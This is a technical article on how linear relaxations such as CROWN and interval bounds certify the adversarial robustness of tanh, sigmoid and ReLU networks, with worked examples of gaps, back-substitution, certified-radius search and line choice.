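At the first layer, the interval's half-width is proportional to the perturbation radius ε. For a neuron whose unperturbed value is zero, doubling a small ε can therefore make the gap seven times as large, while doubling a large ε only doubles it.

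For very wide intervals the gap approaches 2, the full height of the curve. The upper line starts near −1 at the left end of the interval and touches the curve near height 1 at a point d, which moves right only slowly as the interval widens. Most of the line's rise therefore happens before y = 0, where the upper line is close to 1 and the lower line is close to −1. The gap grows slowly, reaching 1.31 at r = 10 and 1.88 at r = 100.

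The choice of slope changes the constant factor, but on small intervals the gap still grows as the cube of the width. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (2019) uses the chord's slope for both lines whenever the interval contains zero, which avoids the binary search for the touching point. Sharing one slope also saves up to three quarters of the memory needed to compute the bounds. On a small interval [−r, r], the gap is then 4r³/(9√3), about 0.257r³, which is 54 per cent larger than with the best slope. On [−4, 4], it is 1.07 instead of 0.825.

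Few neurons have an unperturbed value of exactly zero. Let c be the midpoint of a small interval and h its half-width. With the same cubic approximation, the average gap between the least-area lines comes out as

- h³/6 + (3/2)c²h if |c| ≤ h/3,
- |c|h² if |c| ≥ h/3.

For a neuron with a fixed non-zero midpoint, the gap therefore grows at first as the square of h. The cubic term matters only once the interval extends well past zero on the side opposite the midpoint. At |c| = h/3, where one end of the interval is twice as far from zero as the other, both expressions give h³/3, which is twice the gap for an interval of the same width centred at zero.

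### A longer piece of the curve can be easier to enclose

The interval [3, 6] is six times as wide as [−0.25, 0.25], but its gap is almost the same, at 0.0026. This is because tanh is nearly flat between 3 and 6, rising only from 0.9951 to 1.0000.

For intervals of width 1, the gap is 0.0185 when the interval is centred at zero. It rises to 0.082 on [0, 1] and is 0.078 on [0.5, 1.5], because both intervals contain y = 0.66, one of the two points where the curve bends most. It falls to 0.019 on [1.5, 2.5] and 0.0027 on [2.5, 3.5].

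When an interval [l, u] starts far into the positive tail, the gap stays small however large u becomes. If l ≥ 0, the curve lies between the chord and the horizontal line at tanh(u), which are at most tanh(u) − tanh(l) apart. This is less than 1 − tanh(l), which is about 2e^(−2l) for large l. For example, every interval that starts at 3 has a gap below 0.005.

Widening in the other direction is different because the interval eventually reaches the bend. The next table shows the average gap between the least-area lines for two neurons as their intervals widen, one centered at 0 and the other at 4.5. For [3, 6], this gap is 0.0022, slightly less than the 0.0026 for the parallel lines.

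| Half-width | Average gap, midpoint 0 | Average gap, midpoint 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.251 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.645 | 0.047 |
| 4.5 | 0.896 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 0.952 |
| 7.5 | 1.18 | 1.06 |

At a half-width of 1.5, the second neuron is saturated (its output stays close to 1 over the whole interval), and its gap is less than a hundredth of the first neuron's. Doubling the half-width to 3 makes the second neuron's gap 21 times as large. At 4.5, the left end of its interval reaches zero and the gap reaches one half. By 7.5, its gap is nearly as large as the first neuron's.

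The first-layer neuron from earlier has 784 weights whose absolute values add up to 39.2. If its unperturbed value is 4.5, its half-width is 1.5 at ε = 0.038 and 4.5 at ε = 0.115. Tripling the perturbation multiplies its average gap by more than 200, so measuring the gap at a small radius would be almost no help in predicting this increase.

### Sloped lines overshoot the range of tanh

Tanh never exceeds 1, but a sloped upper line can. On [−4, 4], the upper line is 0.353y + 0.412, which reaches 1.82 at y = 4. The lower line reaches −1.82 at y = −4. A verifier that used only these lines to bound the neuron's output would report the range [−1.82, 1.82], while the true range is [−0.9993, 0.9993].

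On symmetric intervals [−r, r], the upper line exceeds 1 at its right end once r is above about 1.2. The value there reaches 2.31 at r = 10 and approaches 3 as r grows, because for large r the line starts from about −1 and climbs by about 2 over each half of the interval.

Horizontal lines at tanh(l) and tanh(u) give the exact range of a single neuron on every interval, but they discard the output's dependence on the input. On [−4, 4] they are 2.00 apart and enclose an area of 16.0, compared with 6.6 for the sloped lines.

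The loss appears when outputs are combined. Suppose two neurons receive the same pre-activation y in [−4, 4], and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is always zero. Horizontal lines let each output vary independently between −0.9993 and 0.9993, so the bounds on the difference are −2.00 and 2.00. The upper and lower sloped lines have the same slope, so the terms in y cancel during back-substitution. This leaves only the gap between the lines, and the bounds are −0.825 and 0.825. Sloped lines therefore bound the difference more tightly here, even though they give a wider range for each neuron.

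Sloped lines have a much larger advantage on narrower intervals. With y in [0.5, 1.5], horizontal lines bound the difference by ±0.443 and sloped lines by ±0.078. The error of the horizontal lines equals the rise of the curve over the interval, so halving the width roughly halves it, but cuts the error of the sloped lines to a quarter.

This distinction has a general form in interval analysis. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) defines the convergence rate of a bounding method by how fast its excess over the true range shrinks as the input interval narrows. Methods that replace each operation with its interval version generally have an excess proportional to the interval's width, while methods that also use derivatives have an excess proportional to the square of the width. Horizontal lines correspond to the first kind, and sloped lines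 behave like the second.

Horizontal lines remain attractive because they require little computation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes interval bounds as looser than the other linear methods but much less computationally demanding. A verifier can also compute a neuron's range with both interval bounds and another linear method, then keep the tighter limit at each end, since both results are valid.

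### ReLU has a larger gap around zero and none elsewhere

ReLU, max(0, y), has all its nonlinearity in one corner at y = 0. If the interval contains zero, the best upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN that handles only ReLU networks, uses a parallel lower line through the origin. The 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues writes the two lines as

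upper: u(y − l)/(u − l)
lower: uy/(u − l)

The parallel rule for ReLU leaves a constant gap of −lu/(u − l) between its two lines, which is positive because l is negative. The reciprocal of this gap is 1/u + 1/|l|, so the gap grows whenever either end of the interval moves away from zero. Shrinking the interval therefore never widens the gap, whereas it can under CROWN's rule for tanh.

CROWN replaces the parallel lower line with the line y when u ≥ |l| and with the constant 0 otherwise. Its average gap is half the smaller of u and |l|. On [−1, 3], the average gap is 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the parallel lines. On a symmetric interval [−r, r], both methods have an average gap of r/2.

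On the interval [−r, r], tanh's gap is always smaller than ReLU's, which is r/2. It is about a fiftieth of ReLU's at r = 0.25, about a fifth at r = 1, and two fifths at r = 4. Tanh is much easier to enclose on narrow intervals because it is smooth at zero, where ReLU has a corner.

This comparison partly reflects the different output ranges of the two functions. Over [−r, r], ReLU's output ranges from 0 to r, and its gap is half of that range for every r because ReLU has the same shape at every scale. For tanh, the gap is 0.5 per cent of the output range at r = 0.25, 7 per cent at r = 1 and 41 per cent at r = 4. It exceeds 50 per cent above about r = 5.4, where tanh has the larger relative gap.

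When the interval does not cross zero, the relaxation of ReLU is tighter than that of tanh at any width. ReLU equals y if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0, so a single line reproduces it exactly in both cases. On [0.5, 1.5], the gap is 0.078 for tanh and zero for ReLU. ReLU is also tighter when the interval only just crosses zero. On [−0.1, 2], its parallel lines are 0.095 apart, while the gap for tanh is 0.31.

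No straight line matches tanh on an interval of positive width, because tanh curves everywhere except at y = 0. A tanh neuron therefore adds slack as soon as ε rises above zero, usually in proportion to ε², whereas a ReLU neuron with a non-zero unperturbed value adds none until its interval reaches the corner at zero.

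## From the gap at each neuron to the certified radius of the network

How much a gap at a neuron loosens the bound on the margin depends on how strongly that neuron affects the margin. Back-substitution calculates this weight for each neuron as it computes the bound.

### Back-substitution, step by step

Take a network with two hidden layers. Write y₁ and y₂ for the pre-activations of the two layers and z₁ and z₂ for their outputs:

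y₁ = W₁x + b₁, z₁ = tanh(y₁)
y₂ = W₂z₁ + b₂, z₂ = tanh(y₂)
margin = p·z₂ + p₀

For each neuron in the last hidden layer, p holds its weight in the correct class's score minus its weight in the rival's. The lower bound on the margin then takes five steps:

1. Replace each tanh in the last hidden layer by a line. A positive coefficient in p calls for the lower line and a negative one for the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower bound.
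2. Substitute W₂z₁ + b₂ for y₂ and collect terms. Each neuron in the first hidden layer now has a single coefficient. If it feeds several later neurons, contributions of opposite sign partly cancel.
3. Replace each tanh in the first hidden layer by a line, again according to the sign of its coefficient.
4. Substitute W₁x + b₁ for y₁, which leaves a·x + c.
5. Minimise a·x + c over the ball.

Computing the lines in step 1 requires an interval for every entry of y₂, which the verifier obtains from an earlier pass of the same procedure. According to Zhang and colleagues, for m layers of n neurons, the final pass takes on the order of mn³ operations and all passes together take on the order of m²n³. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this procedure to bound the network's output and extends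 it to bound the network's gradient.

A network with one neuron per hidden layer shows the arithmetic. Let the margin be 1.5 − tanh(2·tanh(x)), with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1. On [−1, 1] the lines for the inner tanh are 0.8162x ± 0.0546. They limit its output to ±0.871, so the outer tanh receives a number between −1.742 and 1.742. CROWN's lines on that interval are 0.6327y ± 0.1615. The outer tanh has the coefficient −1, so its upper line applies:

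margin ≥ 1.5 − (0.6327y₂ + 0.1615) = 1.3385 − 0.6327y₂.

Substituting y₂ = 2·tanh(x) turns this into 1.3385 − 1.2653·tanh(x). The coefficient is negative again, so the inner tanh also gets its upper line:

margin ≥ 1.3385 − 1.2653(0.8162x + 0.0546) = 1.2694 − 1.0328x.

The bound is lowest at x = 1, where it is 0.237, which is positive, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum is 1.5 − tanh(1.523) = 0.591, so the lines make the bound 0.354 lower than it could be.

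With more than one input, step 5 uses the dual norm. Moving the input by δ changes a·x by a·δ, and the dual norm of a is the largest value of a·δ over all δ of length 1. For an ℓp ball, it is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, the ℓ₁ ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε, so the largest change in a·x comes from changing only the coordinate with the largest |aᵢ|, and it equals ε times that |aᵢ|.

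The certified radius depends heavily on the norm. For a three-layer tanh network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues certified average radii of 2.48 in the ℓ₁ norm, 0.273 in the ℓ₂ norm and 0.0118 in the ℓ∞ norm.

### The loss inequality

Consider a single replacement at a fixed input x. If neuron i has the coefficient cᵢ, back-substitution replaces cᵢ·tanh(yᵢ) by cᵢ times a line. The bound drops by |cᵢ| times the vertical distance between that line and the curve at yᵢ. Substituting Wz + b for a pre-activation is exact and loses nothing. Adding up the replacements therefore gives an equation:

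margin(x) − bound(x) = Σ |cᵢ| · (distance from the chosen line to the curve at yᵢ(x)).

The sum covers every neuron in every hidden layer. Since the curve lies between the two lines, each distance is at most the gap. Let Gᵢ be the largest gap on the neuron's interval. At the input where the bound is smallest, the margin is at least its own minimum, so

minimum of the bound ≥ minimum of the margin − Σ |cᵢ|Gᵢ.

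Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, proves this inequality for parallel lines, whose gap is constant. The derivation above also covers lines with different slopes.

In the one-neuron chain, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.461 on the loss, with 0.323 from the outer tanh and 1.2653 × 0.109 = 0.138 from the inner one. The actual loss is 0.216 + 0.138 = 0.354, because at x = 1 the input to the outer tanh is 1.523, where its upper line is only 0.216 above the curve.

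The equation also gives a lower limit on the shortfall. At the input where the true margin is smallest, the bound is below the margin by the weighted sum of distances at that input, and the minimum of the bound is no higher than its value there. The shortfall is therefore at least the weighted sum at that input and at most the weighted sum at the input where the bound is smallest. In the chain, both inputs are x = 1, so the two limits are equal.

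A neuron with a gap of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.01 can loosen the output bound by at most 0.008, while one with a gap of 0.05 and a coefficient of 2 can loosen it by up to 0.1. Ranking neurons by gap alone would put these two in the wrong order. The coefficients also depend on the lines, because the slope chosen at one neuron enters the coefficients of all the neurons that feed it.

### An approximation for small balls

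The loss inequality gives a rough formula for the certified radius. It is an approximation and certifies nothing by itself.

Let m₀ be the margin at the unperturbed input and g the dual norm of the margin's gradient there. For small ε, the true margin falls by about gε. The relaxation adds a loss of about qε², because the gap at a neuron with a non-zero unperturbed value grows at first with the square of the interval's width, and the width grows in proportion to ε. The certified radius is then the positive solution of

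m₀ = gε + qε²,

which is

ε = 2m₀ / (g + √(g² + 4qm₀)).

With m₀ = 1 and g = 5, the formula gives:

| q | Approximate certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.153 |
| 50 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 |

At q = 50, the gradient term (from the slope of the margin) and the quadratic term (from the slack of the lines) each use up half the margin. Halving q to 25 raises the radius to only 0.124, because the gradient term remains and the quadratic term grows with the radius. When q is very large, the radius is close to √(m₀/q), and halving q raises it by at most 41 per cent.

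The fraction of the radius lost to the relaxation depends only on qm₀/g². It is one half when qm₀/g² = 2, as is the case for q = 50. For the same q, a network with a smaller gradient or a larger margin therefore loses a larger fraction of its radius.

For one hidden layer, the gap formula for narrow intervals gives an estimate of q. A neuron with first-layer weights wᵢ has an interval of width 2ε‖wᵢ‖₁, so its gap is about ½|tanh″(yᵢ)| · ‖wᵢ‖₁² · ε². Weighting by the output coefficients gives

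q ≈ ½ Σ |pᵢ| · |tanh″(yᵢ)| · ‖wᵢ‖₁².

The neuron used earlier has 784 weights whose absolute values add up to 39.2. If its unperturbed value is 1 and its output coefficient is 0.1, it contributes about 49 to q, so a q of 50 is not extreme for an image classifier. But the quadratic law fails for this neuron well before ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1 it predicts a gap of 4.9, although tanh always lies between the horizontal lines at −1 and 1, which are only 2 apart.

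The formula also omits the margin's own curvature, another term of order ε², which can raise or lower the radius. If a neuron's unperturbed value is zero, the leading term of its gap is cubic in the width, so the neuron contributes nothing to q.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives a certificate of the same form from a constant K that limits how fast the margin's gradient can change. The margin at distance ε is then at least m₀ − gε − ½Kε², and the certified radius is the solution of the quadratic equation with q = K/2. Here q bounds the curvature of the margin instead of the slack of two lines. Because the bound on K holds everywhere, the radius is proven rather than estimated. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) gave an earlier curvature certificate for the ℓ₂ norm, which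 required numerical optimisation.

Entesari and colleagues also use the steepest slope from a given point on a curve to any other point on it. For tanh at x = 2, they give a value just below 0.582. CROWN's lines on [−2, 2] have the same slope, because the tangent CROWN draws through an endpoint is the steepest line from that endpoint to another point on the curve.

### Slack in one layer widens the next layer's intervals

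In the one-neuron chain, the outer tanh receives 2·tanh(x), which lies between −1.523 and 1.523. The linear bounds on the inner tanh give only the wider interval from −1.742 to 1.742. This increases the gap at the outer tanh by about a quarter, from 0.258 to 0.323. In a deeper network, the larger gap would also loosen the interval at the next layer.

For this chain, interval bounds correct the interval because they give the exact range of a single neuron. Tang's general algorithm intersects the ranges from the interval and linear bounds at every layer, so the linear bound never makes that layer's interval looser.

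The final linear bound can get worse even when a neuron's interval and gap both shrink. This happens if the chain uses the exact interval [−1.523, 1.523] for the outer tanh, because its upper line becomes steeper, with slope 0.6815 instead of 0.6327. Back-substitution still replaces the inner tanh by a line that reaches 0.871 at x = 1, so it evaluates the outer line at 1.742, beyond the interval on which that line is tight. The steeper line reaches 1.316 there, compared with 1.263 before, so the bound on the margin falls from 0.237 to 0.184. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) also warns that tighter lines do not always give tighter bounds on the output.

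Interval bounds cannot repair a sum of neurons whose extremes occur at different inputs. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives tanh(2x) − 2·tanh(x), again with x in [−1, 1]:

| Method | Range of the neuron's input | Gap at the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ±0.559 | 0.025 |
| CROWN's lines | ±0.778 | 0.060 |
| Interval bounds | ±2.487 | 0.528 |

Interval bounds combine the lowest value of tanh(2x), at x = −1, with the highest value of tanh(x), at x = 1, although no single input produces both. Intersecting the two ranges leaves ±0.778, and the gap is still more than twice as large as it would be with the exact range.

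### What depth, width and weights do to the shortfall

The theoretical results on this question concern linear and ReLU networks, so they apply to tanh only by analogy. The clearest result, on interval bounds, comes from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which studies networks without activation functions, where all the looseness comes from how the method combines layers. The exact half-width of the output range is |W₂W₁|ε, with absolute values taken after multiplying the matrices, while interval bounds give |W₂||W₁|ε, with absolute values taken before multiplying.

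For example, let one layer compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and let the next layer add the two. The output is 2x₁, so its half-width is 2ε. Interval bounds give each hidden value a half-width of 2ε and give the sum one of 4ε, because they don't account for x₂ cancelling. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact width to the computed width the tightness. Here it is one half. They prove that the tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth in randomly initialised linear networks.

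Back-substitution avoids this loss because it multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so it is exact on a linear network. In a tanh network it keeps the cancellation between slopes, but the loss inequality still adds the neurons' gaps with absolute weights. As a heuristic for the effect of width, suppose n hidden neurons have output weights of size 1/√n with random signs. Their contributions to each coordinate of the gradient partly cancel, and the total stays about the same size as n grows. The bound on the loss adds n terms of size 1/√n, so it grows like √n.

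*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) shows interval bounds exploding from layer to layer in an untrained convolutional network. They grow because each layer multiplies the interval widths by the absolute weights. If a neuron has 1,024 inputs and its weights are independent normal variables with variance 1/1,024, their absolute values add up to about 25, so equal input widths grow about 25-fold in one layer. Tanh stops the explosion because its outputs stay between −1 and 1, which limits the width of the next pre-activation intervals to twice the sum of the absolute weights. But intervals with half-widths near 25 are still almost useless to the verifier.

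Tang studies how weight size affects the error of the parallel relaxation of ReLU networks. In one result, all weights are positive and equal to 1/dᵖ, where d is the number of neurons per layer, and the biases are zero. Each layer then multiplies earlier errors by d^(1−p). With d = 100, weights of 0.001 shrink the error tenfold per layer and weights of 0.1 enlarge it tenfold. As the network gets deeper, the error goes to zero if p > 1, and the expected error grows without limit if p < 1 and ε is large enough.

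Small weights shrink the network's true outputs, and therefore the margin, by the same factor as the error, so the smaller error doesn't make certification easier. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for ReLU networks both the absolute and the relative error can be arbitrarily large, even for relaxations that treat many neurons together.

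Applying linear bounds to more layers doesn't always help. Tang proves that for some ReLU networks, back-substitution all the way to the input gives an arbitrarily worse bound than stopping at a later layer and using interval bounds there.

For tanh with one hidden layer, the estimate of q shows the role of the weights directly. Doubling the first layer's weights while holding the unperturbed pre-activations fixed doubles g but quadruples q. In the rigorous curvature certificate, constants multiply from layer to layer. For the ℓ₂ norm, Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of a composition f(h(x)) by

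K_h · L_f + K_f · L_h²,

where L limits how fast a function changes and K how fast its derivative changes. If the L values exceed 1, this bound can grow quickly with depth. Singla and Feizi's certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 69.79 per cent with two layers to 53.19 per cent with four, though these were separately trained networks, so looser bounds need not be the only cause.

### Searching for the radius

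The closed form for the bound contains the term ε‖a‖₁, but a and c also depend on ε through the intervals and lines. Zhang and colleagues point out that this prevents solving for ε directly, so they use binary search.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a standard version of the search, which keeps a lower and an upper value of ε. Each step attempts the proof at the midpoint. If the proof succeeds, the midpoint becomes the new lower value, and if it fails, the midpoint becomes the new upper value. The search stops when the two values are close enough or after a set number of steps.

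A proof at ε also covers every smaller ball, since the larger ball contains it, so the lower value is always a sound certificate. The upper value only marks a failed proof, and the true radius may be larger. A verifier that can also find counterexamples can establish an actual upper limit. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses a search in which each ε tested leads to a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. The search returns two values that enclose the true radius. If it finishes within its time budget, they differ by no more than a chosen precision.

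*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) starts its search for the certified radius at ε = 0.005, at most doubles or halves ε at each step, and stops after 15 attempts. Its printed pseudocode then returns the next, untested candidate instead of the last ε that was successfully verified. The difference may be small, but only the verified value has been proven.

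Binary search finds the largest certifiable ε only if success is monotone, meaning that a proof at one ε implies that the method would also succeed at every smaller one. CROWN's rule does not guarantee this. Take the margin 3.8 − tanh(x) around x₀ = 2, which always exceeds 2.8, and use the midpoint tangent whenever the interval does not cross zero:

- Up to ε = 2, the interval stays on one side of zero and the proof succeeds.
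- At ε = 2.5, the interval is [−0.5, 4.5]. The upper line starts on a steep part of the curve and reaches 4.25 at the right end, so the bound is −0.45 and the proof fails.
- At ε = 5, the interval is [−3, 7]. The upper line is flatter and reaches only 3.40, so the bound is 0.40 and the proof succeeds.

The proof fails for radii from just above 2 to about 3.7. A search that starts at 2.5 and moves down after the failure ends near 2, while one that starts at 5 finds a certificate immediately. Both results are sound, but the smaller one is due to the path the search took. Interval bounds would remove the problem in this one-neuron case.

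A failed attempt to certify radius ε can still certify a smaller radius. Lines drawn for a ball of radius ε remain valid in every smaller ball, so the inequality margin ≥ a·x + c certifies every radius below (a·x₀ + c)/‖a‖₁, provided that a·x₀ + c is positive. A search can use this value to raise its lower limit without another pass through the network.

### A two-neuron network with an unlimited true radius

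Let a network have one input x and two hidden neurons. The score of the correct class is 1.05 + tanh(2x) and the score of the rival is 2·tanh(x), so

margin = 1.05 + tanh(2x) − 2·tanh(x).

With t = tanh(x), the identity tanh(2x) = 2t/(1 + t²) turns the margin into

margin = 1.05 − 2t³/(1 + t²).

The fraction increases with t, and it stays below 1 because t stays below 1. The margin therefore always exceeds 0.05, so no change to x can alter the answer and the true radius around x₀ = 0 is unlimited.

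Interval bounds take the lowest value of tanh(2x) and the highest value of tanh(x) separately, so their lower bound on the margin is 1.05 − tanh(2ε) − 2·tanh(ε). This bound reaches zero at ε = 0.279, where the true minimum of the margin over the ball is still 1.013.

For CROWN, let k(ε) be the slope of the two lines for tanh on [−ε, ε]. Back-substitution uses the lower line for tanh(2x) and the upper line for tanh(x). The worst input is x = ε, and the bound simplifies to

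1.05 + tanh(2ε) + 2·tanh(ε) − 4ε·k(ε).

This reaches zero at ε = 1.238, more than four times the radius from interval bounds.

| ε | True minimum of the margin | Interval bounds | CROWN's lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.022 | 0.098 | 1.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.887 | −0.636 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.491 | −1.437 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.121 | −1.877 | −0.675 |

Near zero, tanh(2x) and 2·tanh(x) both rise with slope 2, so they cancel in the margin. The sloped lines preserve most of this cancellation, while the horizontal lines lose it, which loosens the bound on the margin by about 4ε. The quadratic formula is not useful here because the gradient is zero and both neurons have an unperturbed value of zero. The leading term in CROWN's loss is cubic in ε.

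CROWN gets this result only if it bounds the margin directly. The main version of the method bounds the two scores separately and subtracts, although Zhang and colleagues note that bounding the difference between the scores is better. In this example, separate bounds certify a radius of only 0.270, slightly less than interval bounds, because the sloped lines overshoot and the terms in x can no longer cancel. The curvature certificate falls in between. If it bounds the bend of each neuron separately, K is 4.62 and the certified radius is 0.674.

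The failed attempt at ε = 2 still certifies a smaller radius. Its linear bound on the margin is about 0.240 − 0.457x, which is positive for every x below 0.52, so this single pass proves a radius of nearly 0.52.

At ε = 1.238, the true minimum of the margin is 0.346, and CROWN's bound is zero. The equation for the loss shows that the whole shortfall comes from one neuron. At x = ε, the lower line for tanh(2x) touches the curve and adds no error. The upper line for tanh(x) is 0.173 too high there, and the coefficient of −2 doubles the error to 0.346. A different upper line for that neuron could therefore give a larger certified radius, even if it left more area above the curve.

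## Choosing lines for the whole network

The two-neuron network has the margin 1.05 + tanh(2x) − 2·tanh(x), and CROWN's upper line for tanh(x) limits the certified radius to 1.238. At that radius the line has slope 0.752, and no other upper line on the interval has less area between it and the curve.

A flatter upper line for tanh(x), with the slope of 0.504 that CROWN already uses for the lower line of tanh(2x), raises the bound on the margin from 0 to 0.262. The true minimum is 0.346. The area between the upper line and the curve triples, but at x = ε the line is 0.042 above the curve instead of 0.173.

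The improvement comes from cancellation. With a common slope α and intercepts −β and β, back-substitution gives

1.05 + (2αx − β) − 2(αx + β) = 1.05 − 3β,

which does not depend on x. This reaches zero at β = 0.35. The steepest pair of lines with that intercept has slope 0.412 and belongs to ε = 1.636, so a looser line at one neuron raises the certified radius by 32 per cent.

### The error that counts

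The loss equation shows why area is a poor guide. A proof depends only on the lowest value of the bound, so the distances between lines and curves matter only at the input where that value occurs, but area weights every point of the interval equally.

The small sigmoid network that Zhang and colleagues certify with one choice of lines but not with another shows the same effect with two inputs. The output ranges printed in their 2022 paper match the margin

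7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂).

With both inputs in [−1, 1], each neuron has the pre-activation interval [−2, 2]. The least-area lines fail, giving the output range [−0.079, 6.073]. Tangents at the two endpoints of the curve succeed, giving [0.177, 5.817], although the gap between them at the midpoint is more than six times the gap between the least-area lines.

In both cases the bound is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the first neuron receives −2, the second receives 0, and the true margin is 0.334. The least-area lower line is exact at the right end of the interval but 0.055 too low at the left end, and the first neuron's weight of 7 multiplies that error. The endpoint tangent is exact at −2. It is much worse at the second neuron, but that neuron's weight is only −1, so the error is not magnified.

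| Lines | Loss at the first neuron | Loss at the second neuron | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area | 0.382 | 0.027 | −0.075 |
| Tangents at the endpoints | 0 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| Endpoint tangent for the first neuron, least area for the second | 0 | 0.027 | 0.307 |

The first two bounds differ slightly from the printed ones because the paper truncates the lines' coefficients. The mixed choice is the best possible and gives an output range of [0.307, 5.693]. Zhang and colleagues find it by numerical search. The two neurons have the same interval but need different lines, so no rule that treats them alike would produce this choice.

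The paper's appendix has a similar case for arctan, with inputs in [−2, −1] and [−1, 0]. Lower lines close to the curve give the output range [−2.614, −1.572], while lower lines farther from it give the narrower range [−2.496, −1.572].

### Tightness of the whole network

Zhang and colleagues therefore define tightness by the result. A choice of lines for all neurons turns each output s of the network into a lower linear bound and an upper linear bound in terms of the input. The choice is network-wise tightest if, for every output s,

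- the minimum of the lower bound over the ball is at least as large as under any other choice, and
- the maximum of the upper bound over the ball is at most as large as under any other choice.

Under this definition, a tighter choice certifies everything that a looser one does. The best lines now depend on the ball, the weights and the output in question. The same lines may not be best for two rival classes, so a verifier either searches separately for each rival or uses a compromise. When Kern and colleagues have several properties to prove, they compromise by optimising the sum of the bounds.

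The definition also treats each score separately. The lines that are best for each score may not be best for the difference between two scores. In the two-neuron network, for example, bounding the scores separately certified a radius of only 0.270. Treating the margin between the scores as the output, as in the sigmoid example, avoids this problem.

Finding the tightest lines is hard once a network has two or more hidden layers. Back-substitution multiplies the slopes of one layer by those of the next, and a product of two variables is neither convex nor concave. The lines in early layers also change the intervals of later neurons, and therefore which later lines are valid. A coefficient may also change sign during the search, and the neuron then needs its upper line instead of its lower one. Because the problem is non-convex, a search can stop at a local optimum that is not the best choice.

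### One hidden layer

These difficulties don't arise with one hidden layer. The pre-activation intervals follow directly from the input ball and don't depend on the choice of lines. The intercept of an upper line with slope α is the largest value of tanh(y) − αy on the interval. This intercept is convex in α because it is a maximum of linear functions of α. It enters the bound on the margin with a negative weight, so its contribution is concave. By symmetry, the contributions from lower lines are also concave. The remaining term, −ε‖a‖₁, is concave because the coefficients in a are linear in the slopes. The bound is therefore jointly concave in all the slopes, so any local maximum is a global maximum.

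This makes it possible to check whether equal slopes are the best choice in the two-neuron network. Let a be the slope of the lower line for tanh(2x) and b the slope of the upper line for tanh(x). The bound is

1.05 − β_a − 2β_b − 2ε|a − b|,

where β_a is the distance of the lower line below the origin and β_b the height of the upper line above it. At ε = 1.636, start with both slopes at 0.412, where both lines touch their curves 1.013 away from zero, and change the slopes by a small amount δ:

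- Raising b alone lowers 2β_b by 2.03δ, but the mismatch between the slopes costs 3.27δ.
- Raising both slopes avoids the mismatch, but β_a grows by 3.27δ because the lower line must still pass through the end of the curve.
- Lowering both slopes increases both intercepts.

The other combinations also lower the bound. Since the bound is concave, 1.636 is the largest radius that any choice of two lines per neuron can certify here. The margin's true minimum at that radius is 0.193, and the true radius is unlimited, so choosing lines recovers only part of the loss.

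Zhang and colleagues' search algorithm varies the touching points instead of the slopes. Where the chord is a valid line, it stays fixed and only the tangent on the other side can move. Otherwise both lines can move within the range of useful tangents. The algorithm starts from random positions and takes gradient steps that raise the bound. Each touching point corresponds to one slope, so changing the variable creates no new local maxima.

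They tested the search on 20 sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, against VeriNet and DeepCert, whose rules minimise area or use parallel lines where possible, and against RobustVerifier, which builds its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint. They report improvements of 22 to 161 per cent in the standard deviation of the certified radii over the test images, not in the average radius. They interpret a larger deviation as greater sensitivity to the individual image. In their other tests the average and the deviation rise and fall together, but the average need not increase by the same percentage as the deviation.

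### Non-negative weights

The other case Zhang and colleagues solve is a network in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative and all first-layer weights attached to the same input have the same sign. Raising one input then moves every neuron's value in the same direction, so all neurons reach their lowest values at one corner of the box and their highest at the opposite corner.

The best lines for each score are exact at those corners, so the lower line has to meet the curve at l and the upper line at u. Their tool, NeWise, follows this rule by using the chord where it is valid and a tangent at the endpoint otherwise. When an interval contains zero and the chord is not valid, NeWise therefore uses the flattest of the useful upper lines, whereas CROWN uses the steepest.

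The theorem is correct, but interval bounds are already exact for each score in such a network, because every neuron reaches its extremes at the same two corners. In the paper's example, after the negative weights are replaced by positive ones, the output range is [1.430, 10.570], which is 12σ(−2) to 12σ(2), the same range that interval bounds give. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best bound on the margin, because the margin subtracts one score from another, which brings back negative weights.

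In the experiments, NeWise certified the largest average radius on all 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, beating the next best tool by 2 to 61 per cent. The paper's largest advertised improvement, 251.28 per cent, is again for a standard deviation, which was 0.0027 for NeWise and 0.0008 for DeepCert on a tanh network with 700 neurons per layer.

### No fixed rule wins on ordinary networks

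For networks with weights of both signs, Zhang and colleagues first compared the three existing tools on 20 sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. RobustVerifier came last on all 20.

The averages for VeriNet and DeepCert differ by less than 3 per cent on every network, which is unsurprising because their lines are often nearly the same. Neither rule was always better, and the comparison gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

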